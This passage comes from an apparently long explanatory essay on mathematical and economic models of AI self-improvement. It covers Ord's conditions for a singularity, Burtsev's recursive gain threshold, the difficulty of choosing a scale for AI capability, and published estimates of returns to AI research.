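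Many recent models get p from the economics of research instead. Ord traces them to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of progress is δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β). L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, while β is positive and accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential.

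If an AI with efficiency A does the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, the workforce is C × A and the growth exponent, p, becomes 1 + λ − β. With made-up values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, replacing a fixed human workforce with AI raises p from 0.6 to 1.2. With the values swapped, p rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and there is no singularity. A singularity requires λ to be larger than β, and economists have tried to estimate their ratio, λ/β, which is called the "returns to research".

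### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of assuming a power of A. He lets the rate of improvement be any function f(A) and asks how long capability takes to climb from its starting level, A₀, to infinity. A tiny rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

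There is a singularity at time t* if and only if this integral is finite. The test requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases, since capability would otherwise stop growing.

One way to follow the test is to add up the time each doubling of capability takes. When f(A) is A², going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and so on. These times add up to 1, so capability doubles infinitely many times in one unit of time. When f(A) is A, every doubling takes about 0.69 units, so the total time grows without limit.

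Ord's example of a case in between is f(A) = A × log A. Going from 2 to 4 takes about 0.69 units, from 4 to 8 about 0.41, and from 8 to 16 about 0.29. The doublings keep getting shorter, so this growth overtakes every exponential. But capability never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. Capability squares every 0.69 units, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

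Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, so the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Ord suggests that growth could fall within it if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this equation to those with a singularity because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this range.

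### Why steps of fixed length never reach infinity

These equations all assume that each improvement feeds into the next immediately, but real feedback has a delay. Ord compares it to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so it gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

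If f(A) = A² again, but each designer finishes its successor before the successor starts work, capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. It remains finite after any number of steps n, because it is the starting level plus n finite gains. The same is true of a steeper function such as e^A, although the numbers are larger.

If capability grows continuously under the same rule, it reaches infinity at t = 1, whereas a single step takes it only to 2. With ten steps, each a tenth as long and adding a tenth of A², capability at t = 1 is about 6.1. More and shorter steps bring it closer to the continuous curve, but it reaches infinity in finite time only if the gains compound infinitely often.

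For this reason, Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, capability doubles once in the first step and more than five times in the fourth, so the doubling time falls towards zero. But the generation time stays constant, which rules out a singularity.

### Ord's theorem

If the steps can get shorter, the result may be different. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the steps continue. He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition.

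A singularity, in which capability passes every finite level before some date, occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without bound over the steps. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many steps can't take it past that bound. Together the conditions are sufficient, because infinitely many steps then fit before some date and take capability past every finite level.

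Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth step takes 1/n units of time and each gain is vastly larger than the last. There is no singularity, because the times add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth step takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to capability. There is a singularity, because the times add up to about 100.6 units while the gains add up to infinity. In the running example, designers that each add 10 would also produce a singularity if the steps took a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on. Capability would pass every level within two months, even though no designer made a larger improvement than the first.

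Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The times add up to four years, at which point the model has a singularity. Moravec found that the speed doesn't have to double each time. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the steps take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64, but if they are only n times as fast, the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total is infinite.

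The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), starts from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that it would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In his two equations, the research community, c, grows as a fixed yearly sum of money, R, buys more machines, and the computing power each dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. Together, these make the growth of c depend on c², which gives a singularity.

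In Solomonoff's main case, yearly spending is a tenth of what it would cost to match the human research community, and the "infinity point" is about 11 years away. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5. A hundredfold difference in spending thus changes the wait by a factor of less than five. He thought the equations would break down before the infinity point, but that research capacity would probably still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

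His budget is fixed in dollars per year, which provides much more computing power than a fixed set of chips because the machines accumulate and each dollar buys better ones over time. Ord points out a further obstacle, which is the time a factory needs to produce each new generation of chips.

### A floor on time and a ceiling on capability

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI might cut the time each kind of improvement takes by a large factor, but he expects each to have some minimum. Once the generation time reaches that minimum, capability grows linearly if each step adds a fixed amount and exponentially if each step adds a fixed percentage.

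Exponential growth may still be very steep. If each step adds 10 per cent, capability multiplies by about 3.1 in a year of monthly steps and by about 142 in a year of weekly ones. While the step is shrinking from a month to a week, growth is faster than exponential because the yearly growth rate is rising. Once the step settles at a week, growth is exponential again, at the higher rate.

A ceiling on capability bends exponential growth into an S-shaped curve. The usual model subtracts a term that is tiny at first and large later, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability, k is the basic growth rate and K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000 and k is 10 per cent, capability grows at 9 per cent when it is at 100, 5 per cent at 500 and 1 per cent at 900.

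Ord puts these pieces together into a sequence that he finds plausible:

- At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential.
- With research fully automated and the generation time near its floor, growth is exponential again at a machine pace.
- As capability nears its ceiling, growth slows and the curve levels off.

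The ceiling could be the limit of intelligence, but Ord lists several that might come sooner. Even the best possible software can get only so much out of a given amount of hardware, and the best neural network might fall well short of the best possible software. The system might also lack the data it needs to learn certain skills, or become so complex that it can no longer improve itself. These ceilings could be orders of magnitude above the starting point. If so, a model with a singularity might describe most of the growth well, even though growth would slow before reaching the singularity.

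Growth can also be fast without having an unusual shape. If AI made everything happen ten times as quickly, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year. Ord considers even this dangerous.

### Gain, delay and rising difficulty

Ord's theorem concerns what happens after infinitely many steps. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) instead asks whether a small improvement in an AI system's research ability today will grow or fade over the following development cycles. Burtsev's model covers the whole research organisation, including its people, and has four main quantities. The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in capability could raise the productivity of later research. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the successor. The hardening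 rate, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises, and τ is the delay before an improvement pays off in new research.

The advantage grows if R = χa/σ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in capability could make research 1.2 per cent more productive, but half of that benefit is lost, leaving 0.6 per cent. If the same improvement makes the next one 0.4 per cent harder to find, R is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the advantage grows. This threshold is similar to Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, but more precise.

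If the delay is zero and the other quantities stay constant, Burtsev's equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + χa − σ, and R is above 1 exactly when the growth exponent p is. In the example, p is 1.2, the same as with the made-up values for Jones's model, and R equals the ratio λ/β. Burtsev mainly adds the delay and the possibility that the other quantities change over time.

The delay, τ, limits how fast a small advantage can grow. However much research an organisation does, the growth rate is at most ln R/τ, or a factor of R per delay period. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the advantage grows by at most 50% every six months. More chips or staff speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they don't change R. An organisation can therefore make rapid progress while R is below 1, and one whose R has just passed 1 may show no visible acceleration.

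Burtsev also lets difficulty rise without limit as a research approach nears its best possible result. R must then eventually fall below 1, which ends the self-amplifying period, although a new approach could start another. Several organisations can also push R above 1 together when none of them does so alone. If two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7 and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.4, their combined R is 1.1. Growth could therefore still be self-amplifying if progress is spread across a whole economy, as Hanson describes.

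Burtsev simulates how long it takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he places halfway to the limit of a research approach, and then superintelligence, which he places four-fifths of the way there. Without feedback, they take 24 and 96 years. With a weak gain that keeps R below 1, they take about 21 and 74 years, so feedback can save decades without becoming self-amplifying. With a gain 30 times as strong, both arrive within five years, less than six months apart.

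Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys, assumed a six-month delay, and had no direct estimates of the gain or the rate at which research gets harder, so these numbers are not forecasts. In the simulations, changing the gain affects the time between AGI and superintelligence much more than the time to AGI, at least under these assumptions.

### What a month and 1,000 chips allow

If every step takes exactly one month, infinitely many steps take infinite time, so there can be no singularity (infinite capability in finite time), however large the gains. Capability can still level off, rise slowly, or grow linearly, polynomially, exponentially or faster than exponentially. A fixed set of chips allows any of these patterns over a limited number of steps, but capability will probably reach a ceiling eventually, because there is presumably a best system that 1,000 chips can run.

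A weaker restriction would fix the chips but not the one-month length of each step. A designer that finished early could hand over to its successor at once, and more efficient training would shorten the next step. Even then, a singularity would require the length of the steps to shrink towards zero on the same hardware.

The remaining shapes are much harder to tell apart with only a few results. Suppose capability starts at 100 and the first two gains are 10 and 15. Two possible rules fit these gains. In the first, each gain is 1.5 times the last, which leads to exponential growth. In the second, each gain is proportional to capability raised to a fixed power of about 4.25, which leads to growth far faster than exponential. After the third step, the rules give capabilities of 147.5 and about 151, a difference that any realistic measurement error would hide. After the seventh, they give about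 422 and about 284 million.

More data is of limited help in identifying the growth curve if the exponent is close to 1. With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give capabilities of 2.37, 2.46 and 2.57 at t = 0.9. By t = 5 they give about 58, 148 and 1,024. At t = 10, the first has reached 1,024 and the second about 22,000, while the third has gone to infinity. To tell which curve applied, an observer would need either very precise early measurements or to wait until the curves had clearly separated. The choice of scale for capability also makes the curve harder to identify.

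Even precise measurements couldn't settle whether growth ends in a singularity, because that depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and any set of data covers only part of that range. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, though someone who had only seen the equation with p might take these rates for the start of a singularity. Rising growth rates are some evidence of explosive growth and falling rates are some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

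Burtsev and Ord therefore want to measure the parts of the process as well as its output. Burtsev would estimate how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, how much of that benefit reaches the successor, and how quickly the work gets harder. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. A singularity is ruled out for as long as generation times are not falling, regardless of benchmark scores.

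## On what scale can an intelligence gain be measured?

So far we have assigned each designer in the example a number, such as 100 or 110. With real systems, it is often clear which of two is better, but not by how much. Suppose a designer builds a successor, the successor builds a third system, and each does better than the last on every problem anyone gives it. We can confidently rank the three. If we label them 100, 110 and 121, capability grows by 10 per cent a step. But the same ranking also fits 100, 110 and 120, which makes growth linear, and 100, 110 and 115, which makes it slow down. Whether progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale we choose.

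Physicists have solved this problem for temperature. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to ask whether warming is speeding up. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. Ratios such as "twice as hot" or "10 per cent hotter" require the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has even the equal intervals of Celsius. Chalmers's thesis is about ratios of intelligence, so it requires a scale that also has a true zero, as Kelvin does.

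This problem is separate from the dispute over what intelligence is. Chollet, for instance, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many skills it has. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on a definition and on a ranking of all AI systems, they still wouldn't know how far apart to place the systems on the scale.

### Chess on three scales

Ord's example is chess, where researchers rate programs with the Elo system. The system models each player as having a strength, so that a player three times as strong as another has three-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

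| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The rating rises linearly. The odds grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.78 every year. The chance of winning rises by 14 percentage points, then 12, 9 and 6, which looks like slowing progress. All three columns describe the same games, so whether chess programs are improving "only linearly" depends partly on which column is used.

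In chess, the odds of winning are arguably the natural measure of skill, since the point of the game is to win. But most work isn't a contest, and a model that beats another on 999 coding problems out of 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. The odds can exaggerate a difference in skill even in chess, where the best programs never lose to people, largely because they avoid clear mistakes, but few of us would call them infinitely better players.

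### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale also changes the growth exponent, p. Suppose dA/dt = kA^p, and let B = A^c, where c is positive. B follows an equation of the same form with exponent 1 + (p − 1)/c. If p is 2 and B is the square of A, the new exponent is 1.5. If p is 1/2 and B is the square root of A, the new exponent is 0, so polynomial growth on one scale is linear growth on the other. Powers can't move the exponent from one side of 1 to the other, but a logarithm can lower it from 1 to 0, since exponential growth in A is linear growth in log A. An estimate of p therefore means little unless the scale is also given.

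Faster-than-exponential growth also disappears when capability is measured on a logarithmic scale. In Ord's earlier example of rising monthly growth rates, capability grows as e^(0.05t²), but its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows only as the square of time.

A singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the shape of growth does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If A passes every finite level before a certain date, log A must do the same, so either both have a singularity or neither does. On the earlier curve with an exponent of 2, both go to infinity at t = 1, although at t = 0.999, when A has reached 1,000, its natural logarithm is still only 6.9. This is of limited use, because observations can't establish a singularity, and the shape of growth over the next few steps, which people could observe, does depend on the scale.

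Whether progress reaches a singularity can depend on the measure, if one measure grows without bound while another stays finite. Ord illustrates this with the average time between failures, a standard measure of reliability in engineering. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That average follows exactly the curve of a growth exponent of 2, even though accuracy only rose in a straight line to 100 per cent.

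Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from how something is measured and not from the thing itself. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Of the measures in use, algorithmic efficiency has the most consistent scale. If a new system does the same work with half the computing power, its efficiency has doubled, and "doubled" has a clear meaning at any level. Many models of self-improvement already use algorithmic efficiency for A.

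Researchers measure efficiency by choosing a level of performance and finding how much computing power is needed to reach it. This measure leaves out what the system can do, so it doesn't capture the gain when a successor solves problems that its designer couldn't have solved with any number of chips.

Ord adds that efficiency could rise to infinity in the model and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of thinking. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off however much computing power is available.

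### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a stated level, often 50 per cent. That length is the model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this method as linking an abstract ability score to a quantity people can interpret, as educators had already done for reading ability.

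Time horizon has a real unit, hours, but it measures task length rather than capability. Hardly anyone believes that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, was a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that this would follow if capability were proportional to time horizon.

Ord compares the time horizon to the time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would complete tasks like METR's perfectly, whatever their length, but it might still lack creativity, need far too many examples to learn something new, or use much more computing power than a rival. METR's tasks stop at 16 hours of human time, and METR doesn't consider the current set suitable for measuring longer horizons, but Ord's objection would stand even with an endless supply of longer tasks. He also doubts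 that the time horizon belongs in a model of self-improvement, because an infinite horizon is an infinite duration, not an infinite speed. An AI that can work alone for a year doesn't necessarily finish its successor any sooner.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the underlying data into coding, mathematics, agentic work (tasks that an AI carries out over many steps), knowledge and writing. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is:

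score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores about 73 per cent, and a model two units better about 88 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results.

On this curve, each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, just as each Elo point multiplies the odds of a win. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts Epoch's index to computer science research, sets ten points equal to one "logit", which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A straight line on such an index therefore means that the odds grow exponentially.

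The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and an earlier version of the scale had GPT-5 at 2.7. Percentage growth in ECI is therefore meaningless. For example, subtracting 50 from scores of 100, 110 and 121 gives 50, 60 and 71, which turns two gains of 10 per cent into gains of 20 and 18 per cent. The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats A as a quantity with a true zero, so ECI can't simply be substituted for A.

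Epoch claims that equal steps on its Capabilities Index (ECI) are comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 20 points would have meant a horizon 16 times as long. The steady line of ECI and the steep curve of time horizons therefore largely show the same progress on different scales, and neither scale is a better guide to the true shape of that progress.

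The equal steps also depend on the assumption that one S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that without this assumption, the data provide little more than a ranking. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If capability were levelling off while new benchmarks measured ever finer differences, the index might keep rising in a straight line, and the statistics could reveal this only if the assumption about the curve were correct.

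A single score also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the score into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It estimates that AI models have passed every group of humans on the scientific axis, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The scientific result may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. Designing AI systems presumably depends on some of these skills much more than others. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field. An AI that was superb at building successors but mediocre at everything else could therefore score low.

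### Counting work instead

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes measuring how much work a successor needs to make the next improvement, rather than how intelligent it is. Work is a count of operations under a rule the experimenter fixes in advance, so it has a unit and a true zero. A system's "grasp" of a task is the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given the same information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing more work.

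Suppose two models try a problem whose answer a program can check, and the first succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts and the second on 40 per cent. Both can solve the problem, but the second is better at it, because it needs only 5 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while the first needs 22.

In Sunehag's terms, a successor shows "positive recursive gain" if its designer helped to produce it and it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the designer would need, or a larger one with the same work and information. On a fixed budget, the question is whether the second improvement is larger than the first.

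His worked example is a program that finds words in an unsorted catalogue. The catalogue has 16 entries, one for each string of four binary digits. To find 0000, the program divides the entries by their first digit, then divides those that begin with 0 by their second digit, and so on, reading 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 digits. It keeps every group it makes, so when it looks for 1000 next, it starts from the eight entries that begin with 1 and reads only 14 digits. The next two searches read 6 and 2 digits.

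Each round makes two more words quick to find, so the improvement is always the same size. The number of instructions per round, including bookkeeping, falls from 735 to 598, 525 and 484. If someone undoes the first division from one round, the next round takes as many instructions as that round did, which confirms that the reduction came from the earlier work.

The savings end when the catalogue is in order, and Sunehag shows that savings of this kind always end. If the first improvement takes w₀ steps of work, and each later system makes an improvement of the same size in at least one step fewer than the system before it, there can be at most w₀ − 1 savings. To show recursive gain after that, the systems must make larger improvements or work from different information.

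The test removes much of the need for an intelligence scale, because it is enough to know whether two improvements are comparable, or which is larger. But the two improvements start from different systems, and Sunehag relies on a common evaluator to compare them. The evaluator's choice of scale can determine the result. In the earlier example, capabilities are 100, 110 and 121, with the same budget for each step. An evaluator that compares differences finds that the second gain is larger, so the successor shows recursive gain. An evaluator that compares percentages finds two equal gains, so the successor shows none.

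A fixed target wouldn't avoid this choice. A system at 110 will reach 115 more easily than one at 100, simply because it starts closer. Sunehag therefore judges each improvement relative to the system that made it. The comparison is most convincing where engineers already agree on what counts as the same improvement, such as a 10 per cent cut in the cost of a training run. But those cases tend to be efficiency gains, which provide little information about new abilities.

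The evaluator must also reward skill at design. A program can pass a finite set of tests by storing the answers. A successor that found such shortcuts with less work would show recursive gain on the tests without being any better at design.

Work isn't always a single quantity, because people do part of it. Sunehag counts human hours and machine operations separately, since a successor may need fewer of one and more of the other. If an improvement that took 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 chip-hours now takes 50 and 3,000, whether it takes less work overall depends on how many chip-hours are treated as equal to one researcher-hour. Experimenters can avoid setting that conversion rate by capping both inputs and comparing the resulting improvements, provided they have an evaluator that can determine which is larger.

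## Does each further improvement need more researchers, computing power and time?

Economists already measure how much research each further improvement takes in technologies such as crops and computer chips, much as Sunehag proposes for AI. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), defines research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Companies rarely publish how many people work on one problem, so the study estimates the number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

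For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues, who use chips as their main example, found that a doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity halved about every ten years. They also found rising effort and falling productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every 16 years.

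The chip figures could be evidence for an intelligence explosion as well as against one. Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the work got harder, and progress would have accelerated. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, research spending also pays for equipment, so the true figure for researchers is probably lower than five.

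### Duplication and harder problems

Jones's equation makes this comparison precise:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Because some work is duplicated, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). When the technology doubles, the same team's growth rate therefore falls to 2^(−0.4), or 76 per cent, of what it was. To keep growth steady, the team has to expand by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 1.74, every time the technology doubles.

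If AI does the research on fixed hardware and A is its efficiency, each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The team only needs to grow by a factor of 1.74 to keep progress steady, so progress speeds up. If we swap the two values, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the team needs to grow by a factor of 2.38 but still only doubles, so progress slows down.

The growth exponent p is then 1 + λ − β, and the returns to research, r, are λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the first case r is 1.25 and p is 1.1, and in the second r is 0.8 and p is 0.9.

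Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 93 per cent as long in the first case and 107 per cent in the second. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 7.5 years in the first case and 13.9 in the second. Only the first case has a singularity, just under 15 years from the start. But over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the times differ by less than a factor of two. When r is close to 1, knowing whether it is above or below 1 therefore does little to help predict the next few years.

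The speed also depends on λ and β themselves. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses working values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β for software. These also give an r of 1.25, but with these values each doubling takes about 95 per cent as long as the last.

### Estimates for software

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively assume that AI's algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both been tripling every year, which would make r about 1.

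In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimate r for five kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish. The research organisation Forethought published two more sets of estimates in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast several kinds of software improved with how fast research effort grew. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden base their estimates on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for both language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

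Most of this work on AI measures how much computing power it takes to train a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the computing power needed to run a model matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the fall in computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with three estimates of training efficiency. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is slightly above 1.

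| Source | Data | Central r | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | A single, narrow program |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 | Uncertain measure of research effort |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | How little practice a system needs to learn a task | – | 0.46–3.67 | Very wide range |
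| *Estimating Idea Production* | Logic solvers | – | 1.28–6.90 | Not AI research in the modern sense |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 | Not AI research in the modern sense |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | Divides growth rates, which can overstate r |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Training efficiency only |
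| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Counts authors of papers as researchers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Counts authors of papers as researchers |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Few open models over a short period |

Most of the ranges include 1, so these estimates don't show whether automated research on fixed hardware would speed up or slow down. Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the work of Erdil and colleagues that the returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

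The measures of research effort are especially weak. Ho and Whitfill count everyone who has published a paper in a field, which gives the wrong growth rate if much of the progress came from a neighbouring field that was growing faster or slower. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that the wrong measure "undermines all subsequent analysis". It also finds that dividing one growth rate by the other, a method used in several of the other estimates, probably overstates r substantially for chess. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better tools and further training, which would make r too low.

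Chan and colleagues use the higher estimates to calculate how fast progress would be if AI took over all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

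However, a λ of 1.40 is odd, because Jones's equation normally keeps λ at 1 or below. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which means that extra researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. If we keep the same r but lower λ to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the more serious doubt is whether r would stay at about 1.4. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

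### Improvements that need bigger computers

The historical record also comes from a period when AI companies were using more and more computing power. Some of the progress these estimates credit to better algorithms may have depended on this growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains a model with a lot of computing power, but fairly small ones when it trains with little.

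Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that algorithms for the first phase of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only about 1.5 times at small scale. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, using the small-scale figure would reduce r by more than half. Nearly all the central estimates in the table would then fall below 1.

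Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing, because the new algorithms only help on a larger computer. A designer with 1,000 chips could keep inventing better algorithms and get no benefit from them.

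In a comment on his own estimates, Davidson suggests that as larger computers became available, researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed set of chips, they would have no new scale to explore, so he lowers his estimate of r.

But companies may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they were looking for them, and had little reason to look for ideas that would help only a small training run. Cunningham and colleagues think that a long-term shortage of computing power, or an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware, might redirect research towards small-scale gains. This seems plausible, since university laboratories already do some such research. However, because few people have had the incentives of a designer with a fixed set of chips, the historical record is weaker evidence about such a designer.

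### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The equations so far treat research as thinking alone, but testing ideas in AI also takes a great deal of computing power. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a public model. If the number of AI researchers grows while the computing power for experiments stays the same, they may have to wait to use the chips.

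How much this matters depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula, with equal weights for experiments (E) and research labour (L), is:

output = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

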